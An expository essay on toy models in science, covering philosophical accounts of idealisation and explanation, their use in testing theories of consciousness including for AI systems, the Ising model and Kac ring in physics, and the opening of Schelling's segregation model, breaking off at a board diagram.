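# Toy models in science and their use for testing theories of machine cognition and consciousness

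## Toy models and the theories of consciousness they are used on

A toy model is an extremely simple and heavily idealised model that scientists use to study something more complicated. Physicists use the Ising model, a grid of two-state magnets, to study how a metal loses its magnetism. Social scientists use Schelling's model, a checkerboard with agents of two colours, to study segregation in cities. More recently, researchers have built simulated creatures, small artificial agents and networks of a few logic gates to examine theories of consciousness and of how machines think.

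The Lotka–Volterra model of predators and prey, from ecology, is a typical example. It has two quantities, R for rabbits and F for foxes, and two equations for how fast they change:

dR/dt = aR − bRF

dF/dt = cRF − mF

In a toy model of predators and prey, rabbits breed at rate a, and foxes eat them at a rate that depends on how often the two meet, represented by the product of their populations, RF. Foxes multiply by eating rabbits and die at rate m. Under these assumptions, the two populations rise and fall in cycles, with the foxes trailing behind the rabbits. The model leaves out weather, disease and hiding places, and it allows fractions of a fox. An ecologist would not use it to count the foxes in a real forest, but it shows that predation is enough to produce cycles.

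In *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, the philosophers Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016) define a toy model as one that is strongly idealised, is extremely simple, and refers to a target. It is extremely simple because it represents only a few of the factors responsible for the target. The target is a real phenomenon, such as the cycles in animal populations, so a model that only tidies up a set of measurements does not count. They add that the concept is vague, because simplicity and idealisation both come in degrees and no sharp line separates toy models from other models. The two also vary independently, so a model can be complicated and still very unrealistic.

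### Two ways of idealising

Suppose a physicist wants to know how long a pendulum takes to swing back and forth. She ignores its colour, which does not affect the answer. Philosophers call this stripping away of features Aristotelian idealisation. She also assumes things that are false, such as that the bob's whole mass sits at a single point and that the string weighs nothing. This deliberate distortion is called Galilean idealisation. With both idealisations, and for small swings without friction, the period is T = 2π√(L/g), where L is the length of the string and g is the acceleration due to gravity.

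Philosophers disagree about where to draw the line between stripping away and distorting. According to Roman Frigg and Stephan Hartmann's *Models in Science*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (revised in 2025), one camp holds that stripping away leaves a description that is partial but true. For others, stripping away also includes leaving out a factor that matters, such as air resistance. Many models idealise by both stripping away and distorting.

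A distortion does little harm if the real system behaves more and more like the model as it gets closer to the model's assumptions. For example, the pendulum formula fits a real pendulum better when the string is lighter. Physicists can also remove this distortion by including the string's weight in the calculation. But some systems behave quite differently at the ideal limit from how they behave anywhere near it, and some philosophers argue that certain distortions cannot be removed from a model without destroying it.

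### Explaining how, and explaining how possibly

On most philosophical accounts, an explanation has to rest on assumptions that are at least approximately true. Toy models rest on assumptions known to be false, so it is puzzling how they could explain anything. Reutlinger and colleagues argue that how a toy model can explain depends on whether it is based on a well-confirmed theory.

An embedded toy model is one that scientists build inside such a framework theory. For example, if a physicist assumes that the Sun and the Earth are the only bodies, Newton's laws give the Earth an orbit that is approximately an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. The assumption is false, but she can use the same laws to add the other planets and calculate how much they disturb the orbit. She therefore has good reason to treat the simple model as approximately true. It gives a how-actually explanation, an account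 of how something did come about.

An autonomous toy model has no well-confirmed theory of this kind to lean on. One example that Reutlinger and colleagues work through is a model of incomes that Drăgulescu and Yakovenko published in 2000. Each agent in it has a single property, an amount of money. At every step two agents, i and j, meet at random, pool their money and split it at random:

new mᵢ = ε(mᵢ + mⱼ)

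new mⱼ = (1 − ε)(mᵢ + mⱼ)

Here ε is a random number between 0 and 1. If the agents start with 30 and 70 and ε is 0.2, they end with 20 and 80. The total money never changes. The model reproduces important qualitative features of real income distributions, including their roughly exponential shape, although its agents have no preferences, expectations or intelligence.

The model's inventors borrowed the idea from the physics of gases, where colliding molecules exchange energy. That physics is confirmed for gases but not for wages, so economists cannot use it to work out what would happen if the agents started to save or to trade in groups. They also cannot assume that the model's false assumptions make no difference to its results. A later version lets agents hold back part of their money and fits the income data better, which suggests that it did matter that agents in the original put all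 their money into each exchange.

Reutlinger and colleagues conclude that a model like this gives a how-possibly explanation, an account of how something could come about without the claim that it did come about that way. Such an explanation can still be useful. If people believe that an outcome requires a particular cause, a model that produces the outcome without that cause shows that they are wrong, and many readers take Schelling's checkerboard this way. Autonomous toy models also help scientists find better models, as the income example shows, and help in teaching students. The conclusion covers only some autonomous toy models and leaves open that others explain how things actually happen.

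In *It's not a game* (2019), Nguyen argues that a simple model can be as accurate as a complicated one if scientists interpret it properly, and that it gives up only precision, in exchange for generality. In *Talk about toy models* (2017), Luczak argues that toy models can serve important purposes without representing anything.

### Between thought experiments and simulations

*On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, by the neuroscientist Larissa Albantakis (2025), is the main defence of toy models in the study of consciousness. It places them between thought experiments and large realistic simulations. A toy model has parts and rules, and anyone can run it, whereas a thought experiment usually has no mechanism. A philosopher can ask readers to imagine a machine that behaves exactly like a person without specifying any of its parts, and the readers may then disagree because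 they have imagined different machines.

Large simulations represent plenty of mechanism but are hard to understand. The sociologist Peter Hedström built a model of youth unemployment in Stockholm with 87,924 agents, whose ages, marital status and work histories he matched to demographic data. The model is far more realistic than Schelling's checkerboard, but Reutlinger and colleagues doubt that a researcher could grasp it well enough to understand unemployment through it. One test, which they take from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, is whether a scientist can tell roughly what a model will do without calculating. Adding detail to a toy model can make it more accurate but harder to grasp.

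### What the theories are about

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2023) uses "consciousness" to mean phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience. A system is conscious in this sense if there is something it is like to be that system, in the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase. Seeing a screen, feeling an itch and picturing a friend's face are conscious experiences. The brain's regulation of hormones involves a good deal of information processing but is not a conscious experience.

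The philosopher Ned Block distinguished phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience, from access consciousness, the availability of information for reasoning, report and the control of action. The two usually occur together in people. Someone who consciously sees a flash, for example, can normally say so. But researchers disagree about whether people experience more than they can report. The distinction matters for toy models because a programmer can make information available to every part of a small system, and check that it is available, without settling whether the system has any experience. The theories below answer that question differently.

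**Integrated information theory (IIT)** starts from experience and reasons towards the physical system that has it. In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) begin with properties they take to be true of every conceivable experience: it exists for the one who has it, and it is specific, unified, definite and structured. They then look for a physical counterpart to each property in a system's cause–effect power over itself, meaning its capacity to affect itself and be affected by itself. To measure unity, they divide the system at its weakest point and calculate how much of that power the separate parts cannot account for. This quantity is φ, or "small phi". A set of units is conscious if its φ is higher than that of every overlapping set. The causes and effects that its subsets specify, and the overlaps among them, form a structure that the theory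 identifies with the experience. The sum of the φ values in that structure is Φ, or "big phi", the quantity of consciousness. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, object that Φ is not well defined for real physical systems and that nobody has computed it for one. Researchers can compute it for small networks of idealised units, which is one reason toy models are so prominent in work on IIT.

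**Global workspace theory (GWT)** is a theory from cognitive science that Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. According to the theory, the mind contains many specialised processes, or modules, that work in parallel on tasks such as recognising faces or recalling events. They share a workspace that can hold only a little information at a time, so their outputs compete to enter it. Information that enters the workspace is broadcast to all the modules, and this broadcast makes it conscious. Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues developed a version for the brain, in which a strong enough signal sets off sudden, widespread and self-sustaining activity that they call ignition. Butlin and colleagues point out that researchers usually present GWT as a theory of access consciousness. It becomes a theory of experience only if we also assume that access and experience coincide.

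**Higher-order theories (HOT)** hold that a mental state is conscious when the system represents itself as being in that state. A visual representation of a red apple is first-order because it is about the world, while a representation of oneself as seeing a red apple is higher-order. *Higher-order theories of consciousness and what-it-is-like-ness* (2017) adds a common restriction, that the higher-order state must not seem to come from inference or observation. For example, a woman who works out from a friend's remarks that she must be jealous does not thereby feel jealous. In one recent version, a monitoring mechanism sorts reliable perceptual signals from noise, and the signals it tags as reliable are conscious. Supporters cite a 2006 experiment by Lau and Passingham in which people identified shapes equally well under two conditions but more often reported seeing them in one. This result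 suggests that awareness can change while performance stays the same, although that conclusion assumes people's reports are accurate.

**Attention schema theory (AST)** is an attempt to explain why people claim to be aware. In *The attention schema theory*, Graziano and Webb (2015) describe attention as the competition among signals for the brain's limited resources. They propose that the brain controls attention using a simplified model of it, much as it controls the arm using a rough model of the body. The model leaves out neurons and competing signals, and describes attention as something like a mental grasp of an object, with no physical mechanism. A brain that relies on this description will report that it is subjectively aware of, for example, an apple in front of it. The theory makes the testable prediction that attention should still occur without awareness, but that the brain should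 control it less well. In *Illusionism Big and Small*, Graziano (2024) classes AST as an illusionist theory, a theory that consciousness is not quite what people take it to be, and suggests that "caricature" may be a better word than "illusion".

Experiments on people have not settled which of these theories is right. In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2025), the Cogitate consortium compared IIT with the neural version of GWT in 256 participants, using predictions that supporters of both theories had helped to fix in advance. The results fitted some predictions of each theory and challenged central claims of both. The consortium did not find the sustained synchronised activity at the back of the brain that IIT predicted, and it generally did not find the ignition that GWT predicted would occur when a picture disappears.

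### Computation or physical structure

Computational functionalism is the view that performing the right computations is necessary and sufficient for consciousness. On this view, a system's material matters only because it limits which computations the system can perform, so a suitably programmed computer could be conscious. Butlin and colleagues adopt the view as a working hypothesis. They point out that two machines can give the same answers to the same questions while running different algorithms, and that a functionalist may hold that only one of them is conscious, because the steps that produce the answers matter as well as the answers.

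GWT, HOT and AST can all be interpreted to fit this view, since their supporters describe them largely in terms of what information does. IIT does not fit, because according to IIT consciousness depends on the physical causes and effects among a system's parts, so a computer could run the same algorithm as a human brain and have no experience. Butlin and colleagues leave IIT out of their assessment of AI systems for this reason. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes a framework that extends their method to theories of causal structure and to views that tie consciousness to a particular material.

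Toy models can make this disagreement concrete. If two small systems perform the same computation but are wired differently, a functionalist has to treat them alike, while IIT may imply that only one has experience. The two sides can disagree in this way even if they agree on every fact about how the systems work.

### Three uses, and a difficulty

Albantakis describes three uses for toy models in the science of consciousness. She helped develop IIT, and this may influence her judgements of its rivals.

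Toy models can test whether a theory is coherent. Many theories of consciousness exist only as verbal descriptions or as accounts of the human brain, and a vague description can hide a gap. Someone building a global workspace has to decide what counts as a module, how many modules must receive a broadcast, and what to do when one workspace sits inside another. Albantakis argues that global workspace theory offers no principled answers to these questions. Supporters of the theory could reply that their models were meant to reproduce signals in the brain, which she acknowledges, and that a theory may be worth having before it is exact.

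Toy models also help researchers derive predictions. In a small network, they can fully work out what a theory's assumptions imply, and some of the implications are surprising enough to test on people. IIT, for example, implies that neurons that are not firing can still contribute to an experience if they could have fired and made a difference. Albantakis shows this with simple examples, and experimenters are looking for evidence of it in the brain.

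The last use is to expose philosophical problems. If a trivial system meets all of a theory's conditions for consciousness, the theory's supporters must either accept that the system is conscious or add another condition. Albantakis considers it unscientific to add a minimum size, or a requirement of living tissue, just to avoid an awkward result. That seems fair when the new condition explains nothing else, though a supporter might have independent evidence that size or biology matters.

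Most of her examples are networks that illustrate IIT, and she calls them embedded toy models because they belong to a theory. The Sun-and-planet model explains the Earth's orbit because Newtonian mechanics is so well confirmed within its range, but no theory of consciousness has comparable support. A network built within IIT can show what IIT implies about that network, but that implication is no more credible than IIT itself.

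Critics also worry, more basically, that consciousness seems to go with complexity, while toy models are simple by design. But several theories propose mechanisms that a handful of neurons could implement, a point known as the small-network argument. Supporters of these theories therefore can't dismiss toy systems as irrelevant without saying what those systems lack.

The main difficulty is that nobody can check from the outside whether a toy system has any experience. A physicist can compare the Ising model with a magnet, and an ecologist can check a population model by counting foxes. But if a theory implies that a network of five units is faintly conscious, no measurement of the network could confirm or refute it, because the network's behaviour and wiring are already fully known and the dispute is over whether they make it conscious. Albantakis proposes testing theories on healthy adults,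 who know their own experience and can report it, and then extending the best-supported theory to other systems. Any conclusion about the five units would then rely on evidence from humans alone, and would be correct only if a theory that works for humans also holds for something so unlike them.

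## Two toy models from physics: the Ising model and the Kac ring

Physicists can often check a toy model, either by measuring a real material or by calculating exactly what the model implies. The Ising model leaves out almost everything about real materials, yet it agrees closely with some measurements on them. The Kac ring, a circle of black and white balls, resembles no material. Physicists use it to examine an argument about why a gas spreads out and does not gather together again.

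### The Ising model

Iron is magnetic at room temperature but loses its magnetism above about 770 °C. This abrupt change is a phase transition, like the boiling of water. Wilhelm Lenz proposed a simple model of it in 1920, and his student Ernst Ising solved the one-dimensional version in his doctoral thesis a few years later.

The model is a lattice in which each site has a spin, s, equal to +1 (up) or −1 (down). The energy of an arrangement of spins is

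E = −J Σ sᵢsⱼ − h Σ sᵢ

The first sum runs over all pairs of neighbouring sites and the second over all single sites. The positive number J sets the strength of the interaction, and h is an external magnetic field, which is zero from here on. Two neighbouring spins contribute −J to the energy if they are equal and +J if they are opposite, so an opposite pair has 2J more energy than an equal pair.

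At temperature T, an arrangement has the probability

P = e^(−E/kT) / Z

where k is Boltzmann's constant. The exponential is the arrangement's Boltzmann weight, and Z is the sum of the weights of all arrangements, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. For a lattice of only two spins, agreement is e^(2J/kT) times as likely as disagreement. That ratio is about 7.4 when kT equals J, but only 1.2 when kT is ten times J. Since this rule comes from statistical mechanics, a well-confirmed theory, the Ising model is an embedded toy model.

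A magnet corresponds to a very large lattice in which most spins point the same way without an external field aligning them. Whether this can happen depends on how many dimensions the lattice has.

### A chain and a square lattice

Take a chain of N spins, all up, and turn over every spin to the right of some point. Only one pair of neighbours now disagrees, so the new arrangement costs 2J, however many spins have turned over. But the boundary between the two domains can sit in about N different places. Physicists weigh energy against the number of arrangements using the free energy, which changes here by

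ΔF = 2J − kT ln N

If ΔF is negative, the chain is more likely to have a boundary than not. At any temperature above zero, ln N exceeds 2J/kT once the chain is long enough, so the chain breaks up into domains. This takes about 55 spins when kT is half of J and nearly 500 million when kT is a tenth of J. A short, cold chain can therefore look like a magnet even though the model has no magnetic phase above zero temperature.

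The chain is simple enough to solve completely. Each pair of neighbours disagrees with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(2J/kT)), independently of the other pairs. Two spins r places apart agree if an even number of the neighbouring pairs between them disagree, so the average of their product is (1 − 2p)^r. This shrinks towards zero as r grows, so distant spins are nearly independent.

Ising thought that the three-dimensional model would have no transition either. Rudolf Peierls showed in 1936 why more dimensions make a difference. On a square lattice, an island of down spins in a sea of up spins has a boundary that runs all the way round it. If the boundary has length L, the island costs 2JL, so bigger islands cost more. There are also more possible shapes for a long boundary, but only up to a point. Someone drawing the boundary has at most three directions to choose from at each corner, which gives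 at most about 3^L shapes from a given starting point. Their total weight is at most

(3e^(−2J/kT))^L

When kT is below 2J/ln 3, or about 1.82J, the quantity in brackets is less than 1 and long boundaries become exponentially rare. At low enough temperatures the down spins therefore stay in small, scattered islands and the lattice remains magnetised.

Peierls's count is too generous, because many of the 3^L paths cross themselves or never close. Lars Onsager solved the square lattice exactly in 1944, and the transition comes at

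kT/J = 2/ln(1 + √2) ≈ 2.27

The rough estimate has the same form, with 3 in place of 1 + √2, which is about 2.41. The exact solution also gives the average spin in the magnetised phase:

M = [1 − sinh(2J/kT)^(−4)]^(1/8)

M is 0.91 when kT/J is 2.0, 0.78 at 2.2 and still 0.61 at 2.26, but zero at 2.27. The energy formula contains no special temperature. The transition comes entirely from many spins interacting with their neighbours.

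### Universality

Just below the critical temperature, T_c, the magnetisation follows a power law:

M ∝ (T_c − T)^β

The power β is a critical exponent. On the square lattice β is 1/8, so moving ten times closer to the critical temperature reduces M by a factor of about 1.3. In the three-dimensional model β is about 0.326 and the factor is about 2.1.

Fluids behave in the same way. Below a fluid's critical temperature, its liquid and vapour have different densities, and the difference shrinks to zero as the temperature rises to the critical point. In 1945 Edward Guggenheim compared eight fluids, including neon, oxygen and methane, and found that the density difference followed a power of about 1/3 in all of them. The Ising model can serve as a crude picture of a fluid if an up spin stands for a molecule and a down spin for an empty space. But a methane molecule has very little in common with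 a lattice site, so the picture alone gives little reason to expect the numbers to match.

They match, and so do the values for other exponents. The table compares the model's exponents with rounded values from experiments on ordinary fluids and on uniaxial magnets, which are crystals such as iron fluoride whose atomic magnets point one way or the other along a single axis.

| Quantity near the critical point | Exponent | Square lattice, exact | Three-dimensional model, calculated | Fluids and uniaxial magnets, measured |
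|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetisation, or density difference | β | 0.125 | 0.326 | 0.32–0.33 |
| Response to a small field or pressure | γ | 1.75 | 1.237 | 1.23–1.25 |
| Distance over which sites stay correlated | ν | 1 | 0.630 | 0.63–0.64 |

Older theories predicted β less accurately. If each spin responds to the average of all the others instead of to its own neighbours, β is 1/2, which is well outside the measured range.

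Systems with the same exponents belong to the same universality class. Iron is outside the Ising class because its atomic magnets can point in any direction. For magnets of that kind, theory gives a β of about 0.37, and measurements on nickel give about 0.38. In the crystal K₂CoF₄, the magnetic atoms interact almost entirely within flat layers, and β is about 0.12, close to the exact value for the square lattice. The exponents therefore depend on both the number of dimensions and the number of directions in which a spin can point.

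The critical temperature, unlike the exponents, depends on details such as the type of lattice. In the two-dimensional model, kT/J at the transition is 1.52 on a honeycomb lattice, 2.27 on a square one and 3.64 on a triangular one, but the exponent β is 1/8 on all three. A physicist therefore could not use the Ising model to predict that iron loses its magnetism at 770 °C.

The renormalisation group explains universality. Leo Kadanoff, Kenneth Wilson and others developed this method in the 1960s and 1970s. It blurs a system step by step and tracks how the system's description changes. For example, suppose neighbouring spins in the Ising chain have a correlation of 0.96, and every second spin is removed. The remaining neighbours were two places apart, so their correlation is 0.96², or about 0.92. They form another Ising chain with a weaker interaction, as if the chain had become hotter. Repeating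 the step gives 0.85, then 0.72, then 0.52, and eventually no correlation at all. The same happens to any chain above zero temperature, so all such chains are disordered at large enough scales.

In two or three dimensions, the physicist replaces each block of spins with a single spin. Below the critical temperature the blurred lattice looks more ordered at every step, and above it the lattice looks more disordered. Exactly at the critical temperature, the description approaches a fixed point, where further blurring changes nothing. Adding a weak interaction between second neighbours changes the critical temperature, but the effect of the addition shrinks with each round of blurring, so at its new critical temperature the model ends up at the same fixed point. The exponents depend only on how quickly nearby models move away from that fixed point, so all the models that reach it have the same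 exponents.

### Minimal-model explanation

In 2014, the philosophers Robert Batterman and Collin Rice used cases like this one to argue that some models explain because scientists can show that the details they leave out make no difference. They were challenging the common view that a model explains a real system because the two share important features, such as the same causes. *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*, a defence of their account, describes how they borrowed the term "minimal model" from the physicist Nigel Goldenfeld, who used it for the model that "most economically caricatures the essential physics".

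Batterman and Rice's main example is a model of flowing liquid in which particles hop around a hexagonal lattice according to a simple rule. When averaged over large areas, the model accurately reproduces the flow of a real fluid through a pipe, fastest in the middle and slowest at the walls. They use renormalisation to identify what the lattice particles and real fluids share: interactions are local, certain quantities stay constant, and the system has certain symmetries. They argue that a good explanation should list these features and also establish why they are necessary, why everything else is irrelevant, and why such different systems share them. *Market Crashes as Critical Phenomena?* (2017) describes the physicists' model of critical phase transitions as a paradigm case of this kind of explanation.

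Marc Lange raised three objections in 2015. First, if a magnet and the Ising model belong to the same universality class, the magnet should explain the model just as well as the model explains the magnet, because membership of the class is symmetrical. But scientists never explain a simple model's behaviour by pointing to a messy real system. Second, he argued that reaching the same fixed point is a common feature, so the account turns into a version of the view it was meant to replace. Third, he saw no reason why an explanation must answer every question it raises. An explanation that appeals to a symmetry, for instance, can be complete without explaining why the symmetry holds.

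According to *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*, Lange misunderstood what Batterman and Rice wanted to explain, which was a pattern across many different systems, such as the shared exponents, rather than the behaviour of one magnet. On this reading, the calculation that puts the Ising model and the magnet in the same class explains why they behave alike, and the model itself does not explain the magnet.

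This answers the objection about symmetry, but it means that the renormalisation argument provides most of the explanation, and the Ising model is just one member of the class that is easy to study. Lange's second objection is harder to dismiss, because the systems in a class do share features, such as their number of dimensions. Batterman and Rice add a requirement to demonstrate that those features are the ones that matter. Without such a demonstration, a match between a toy model and a real system could be a coincidence.

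With the demonstration, a physicist can rely on a very crude model for exact numbers. *There's Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2023) argues this for the point at which smooth flow turns turbulent in certain fluids, where a minimal model in the right universality class describes the change with quantitative accuracy. But such demonstrations are uncommon outside physics. Batterman and Rice also count R. A. Fisher's model of why most species have about as many males as females as a minimal model, although it does not use the renormalisation group.

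Strictly speaking, only an infinite lattice has a phase transition. In a finite one, M changes very steeply but smoothly with temperature, because Z is a sum of finitely many smooth terms. Every real magnet is finite, but Jingyi Wu argues that the explanation does not depend on an indispensable false assumption, in an abstract in *Philosophie der Physik III* (2018), the programme of a German Physical Society session. On Wu's account, the important step is to work out how models behave close to the fixed point, and finite systems have the properties this requires. The infinite lattice is then just a convenient approximation to a very large one.

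### The Kac ring

Perfume from an open bottle spreads through a room and does not go back in. Yet the laws of mechanics work equally well forwards and backwards in time. A film of two molecules colliding, played backwards, would show another collision that obeys the same laws. In 1872 Ludwig Boltzmann tried to derive the one-way behaviour of gases from the laws of mechanics. He defined a quantity, H, that depends on how the molecules' velocities are distributed, and argued that collisions could only lower it until the gas reached equilibrium.

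Boltzmann's derivation assumed that the velocities of two molecules about to collide are independent of each other, an assumption called molecular chaos or molecular disorder. His critics pointed out that the conclusion could not be strictly true. Josef Loschmidt observed that if every molecule reversed its velocity, the gas would pass back through its earlier states and H would rise. Ernst Zermelo based his objection on Henri Poincaré's theorem that an isolated mechanical system of this kind almost always returns arbitrarily close to its starting state if it runs for long enough.

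A gas is too complicated for anyone to follow the argument molecule by molecule, so in 1956 the mathematician Mark Kac proposed a model in which every step is easy to check. N sites lie on a circle, and each holds a black or a white ball. Markers sit on m of the N edges between neighbouring sites. At each time step, every ball moves one site clockwise and changes colour if it crosses a marker. The markers do not move. *Boltzmann's Dilemma* (Gottwald and Oliver, 2009) gives a full treatment.

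The rules involve no chance, and they are reversible. If the balls move anticlockwise instead, they cross the same markers in the opposite order and recover their earlier colours. Every ring also returns exactly to its starting state within 2N steps. After N steps each ball is back at its own site and has crossed all m markers once. It has its original colour if m is even and the opposite colour if m is odd, in which case another N steps restore the original.

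An observer who stands too far away to see individual balls sees only a shade of grey. Let B and W be the numbers of black and white balls, and let D be the difference, B − W. Of these balls, b black ones and w white ones are about to cross a marker. A black ball that turns white lowers D by 2 and a white ball that turns black raises it by 2, so

D(t+1) = D(t) + 2w − 2b

This equation is exact, but the distant observer cannot use it, because b and w depend on where every ball and marker is. The equivalent of molecular chaos is to assume that a ball's colour has nothing to do with whether there is a marker in front of it. The fraction of balls about to change colour is then m/N among black and white balls alike, so b = (m/N)B and w = (m/N)W. Substituting these gives

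D(t+1) = (1 − 2m/N) D(t)

and therefore

D(t) = (1 − 2m/N)^t D(0)

As long as fewer than half the edges carry markers, D decays steadily to zero, and black and white become equally common on the ring. This is the ring's version of Boltzmann's result. It contradicts the rules it is supposed to follow from, because under those rules D must eventually return to its starting value, and a D that decays steadily to zero never does.

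### A ring of 1,000 balls

Suppose a ring has 1,000 black balls and 100 markers at random places. The factor 1 − 2m/N is 0.8. In the first step exactly 100 balls turn white, and D falls from 1,000 to 800, matching the formula. After 10 steps the formula gives 107, and after 20 steps about 12, or roughly 1% of the original difference. By step 1,000 it gives practically zero. But because 100 is even, every ball in the real ring is black again at step 1,000, and also at step 2,000. With 101 markers, the balls would all be white at step 1,000 and all black at step 2,000.

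The recovery mirrors the decay. After 980 steps, each ball has crossed all but 20 of the edges. Since the full circle has an even number of markers, a ball has changed colour an odd number of times if and only if the remaining 20 edges hold an odd number of markers. The difference at step 980 is therefore the same as at step 20, and it returns to 1,000 once the balls have crossed the remaining edges.

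Gottwald and Oliver show that the formula is correct as an average. They imagine a large collection of rings that start with the same balls, but in which each edge independently has a probability μ = m/N of holding a marker. A ball keeps its colour if it has crossed an even number of markers. For up to N steps, the average effect of t edges on a ball is

Σⱼ (−1)^j × (probability of j markers on t edges) = (1 − 2μ)^t

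The same calculation gives the correlations in the Ising chain, with boundaries between domains in place of markers. In the Kac ring, the balls start to pass markers for a second time after N steps, so the edges are no longer independent. The average then grows until it returns to its starting value at step 2N.

The average can be a poor guide to a single ring. For 1,000 balls at step 20, the average difference between the numbers of white and black balls is only 12, while Gottwald and Oliver's formula for the variance gives a standard deviation of about 67. One ring might have 60 more white balls than black, and another 80 more black than white. Larger rings are more predictable because the spread grows only as the square root of the number of balls. In a ring of a million balls with a marker on a tenth of the edges, the average difference at step 20 is about 11,500 and the standard deviation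 about 2,100. With as many balls as there are molecules in a jar of air, a visible departure from the average in the first million steps would be extremely unlikely.

Some arrangements of markers do not fit the formula. If there is a marker on every second edge and all the balls start white, half of them are black after one step and all of them after two. After four steps they are all white again, and the cycle repeats. According to the formula, D should fall to zero at the first step and stay there. Such patterns exist for a ring of any even size, but random placement almost never produces them in a large one.

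### What the ring shows about molecular chaos

The ring shows that molecular chaos is an extra assumption and not a consequence of the mechanics. Luczak (2015), in *On Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics*, discusses reversing a ring after one step. In the example above, the ring then has 900 black balls and 100 white ones, and each white ball has just crossed a marker. If the balls now move backwards, all 100 white balls cross markers and none of the black ones do, so D returns to 1,000. Under molecular chaos, 10 white balls and 90 black ones would change colour, and D would fall from 800 to 640. The assumption holds for the forward step but fails when that step is reversed, which is how reversible rules can produce an irreversible result.

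Loschmidt was therefore right that the one-way law cannot hold for every state, and Zermelo that it cannot hold forever. *Dynamics of the Kac Ring Model with switching scatterers* (2025), which extends the model, points out that Zermelo's objection is valid for any finite number of particles. A weaker form of Boltzmann's conclusion still holds, which is that most large rings that start far from grey will become grey and stay grey for much longer than they took to get there.

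Counting arrangements helps to explain why grey is so common. Only one arrangement of 1,000 balls is entirely black, but about 10^299 arrangements have exactly 500 balls of each colour. Gottwald and Oliver define the ring's entropy as the logarithm of the number of arrangements with the same number of black balls, so entropy is highest when the ring is grey. These counts do not guarantee that a ring will stay grey, as the ring with a marker on every second edge shows.

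The Kac ring does not explain why time seems to have a direction. If a ring is entirely black now, the formula for how it turns grey works equally well when the balls move anticlockwise, so the ring becomes grey towards the past as well as towards the future. The one-way behaviour comes from starting in a very unusual state and following the ring only forward in time. Something outside the model has to explain why the starting state was unusual.

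The ring also returns to its starting state much sooner than a gas would. Doubling the number of balls doubles the time a ring can take to return, whereas the return time of a real gas grows exponentially with the number of molecules. Gottwald and Oliver also warn against pressing the comparison with thermodynamics too far. The ring has only one large-scale quantity, its greyness, so nobody could build anything like a steam engine inside the model.

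### A model that represents nothing

In *Talk about toy models*, Joshua Luczak uses the Kac ring to argue that toy models differ from approximations and idealisations, which he takes to describe a real system imperfectly. On his account, the ring does not describe any real system, even imperfectly. No gas consists of balls that move in step around a circle and change colour at fixed points. Physicists use the ring to examine the reasoning in Boltzmann's theory.

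The Kac ring works much like a counterexample in logic. It has reversible laws and can have any number of parts, yet it eventually returns to its starting state. This makes it invalid to argue that a system must always move steadily towards equilibrium just because it has reversible laws and a great many parts, even if nothing in nature resembles the ring. The ring also shows which additional premise would repair the argument, and for how long the repaired version holds.

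Luczak makes the same case in the German Physical Society programme for an older toy model, Paul and Tatyana Ehrenfest's urn model, which has numbered balls in two boxes. Someone repeatedly draws a number at random and moves that ball to the other box, and the boxes gradually even out. With N balls, the average difference between the boxes shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2/N at each draw, much as in the ring. But the random draw is part of the urn model's rules, so the model cannot show how probability gets into a theory of deterministic motion, which is what Kac designed the ring to investigate. Luczak (2023), in *Toys as tools for good science*, returns to the claim with more historical examples and connects it to the idea that whether a model represents something depends partly on what its user intends.

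One could argue that the ring does represent something, namely features it shares with Boltzmann's gas, even though it represents no particular gas. Both have a large-scale quantity that many different arrangements can produce, and both follow reversible small-scale rules that bring them back to their starting state. On this view, the ring still meets Reutlinger and colleagues' definition, which requires a toy model to refer to a target. The disagreement is partly about the word "represent". Both sides can agree that the ring is a good test of Boltzmann's reasoning and that it would be useless for predicting how fast perfume spreads.

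Whether real gases satisfy molecular chaos is a separate problem that has required much harder mathematics. In 2024 Yu Deng, Zaher Hani and Xiao Ma rigorously derived Boltzmann's equation for long times from the motion of colliding particles. Dekkers and Landsman (2025), in *Irreversibility and randomness*, point out that the derivation concerns an average over many possible gases, so it does not identify which individual gases obey the equation. They use the Kac ring and the urn model to explore what an answer could look like. Their proposal relies on algorithmic randomness. A sequence is algorithmically random, roughly, if no computer program much shorter than the sequence can generate it. A ring with a marker on every second edge is not random in this sense, because a short program can generate the whole pattern. In the limit of an infinitely large ring, suitably random starting conditions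 ensure that the decay formula holds for that individual ring and not just on average, although Dekkers and Landsman stress that less randomness might be enough. They regard it as a major open problem to justify the similar assumption in the derivation for real gases, that the particles start out independent.

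## Schelling's model of segregation and the dispute over what it teaches

Thomas Schelling's model of segregation is the best-known toy model in social science, but it has no supporting theory comparable to the statistical mechanics behind the Ising model. Schelling, an economist, wanted to know how far a city could divide by colour through individual choices alone, without anyone organising or intending it. *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (Schelling, 1971) describes a game that a reader can play with pennies and nickels on squared paper. Economists and philosophers still disagree about what anyone can learn from it about real cities.

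The game has two groups of agents, scattered at random over a grid. Each agent occupies one square, and 25% to 30% of the squares stay vacant to leave room to move. An agent's neighbours are the agents in the eight surrounding squares, or fewer at the edge of the board. Its tolerance threshold is the smallest share of neighbours from its own group that it will accept. An agent whose share falls below the threshold moves to the nearest vacant square that meets it, with distance counted in horizontal and vertical steps. Agents do not anticipate each other's moves. Play continues until every agent is satisfied or no dissatisfied agent can find a better square.

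### Three moves on a small board

The board below has six Xs, six Os and four vacant squares, marked with dots. Each X or O is an agent, and it is satisfied if at least half of its neighbours are the same letter. The agents take turns column by column from the left, and top to bottom within a column. Agents that become dissatisfied during play wait until those dissatisfied at the start have had their turns.

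```
     Start       Move 1      Move 2      Move 3
     1 2 3 4     1 2 3 4     1 2 3 4     1 2 3 4
A    X X O .     X X O .     X X O .     X X O .
B    O X O O     . X O O     X . O O     X . O O
C    . O X X     O O X X     O O X X     O O . X
D    O . X .     O . X .     O . X .     O . X X
```

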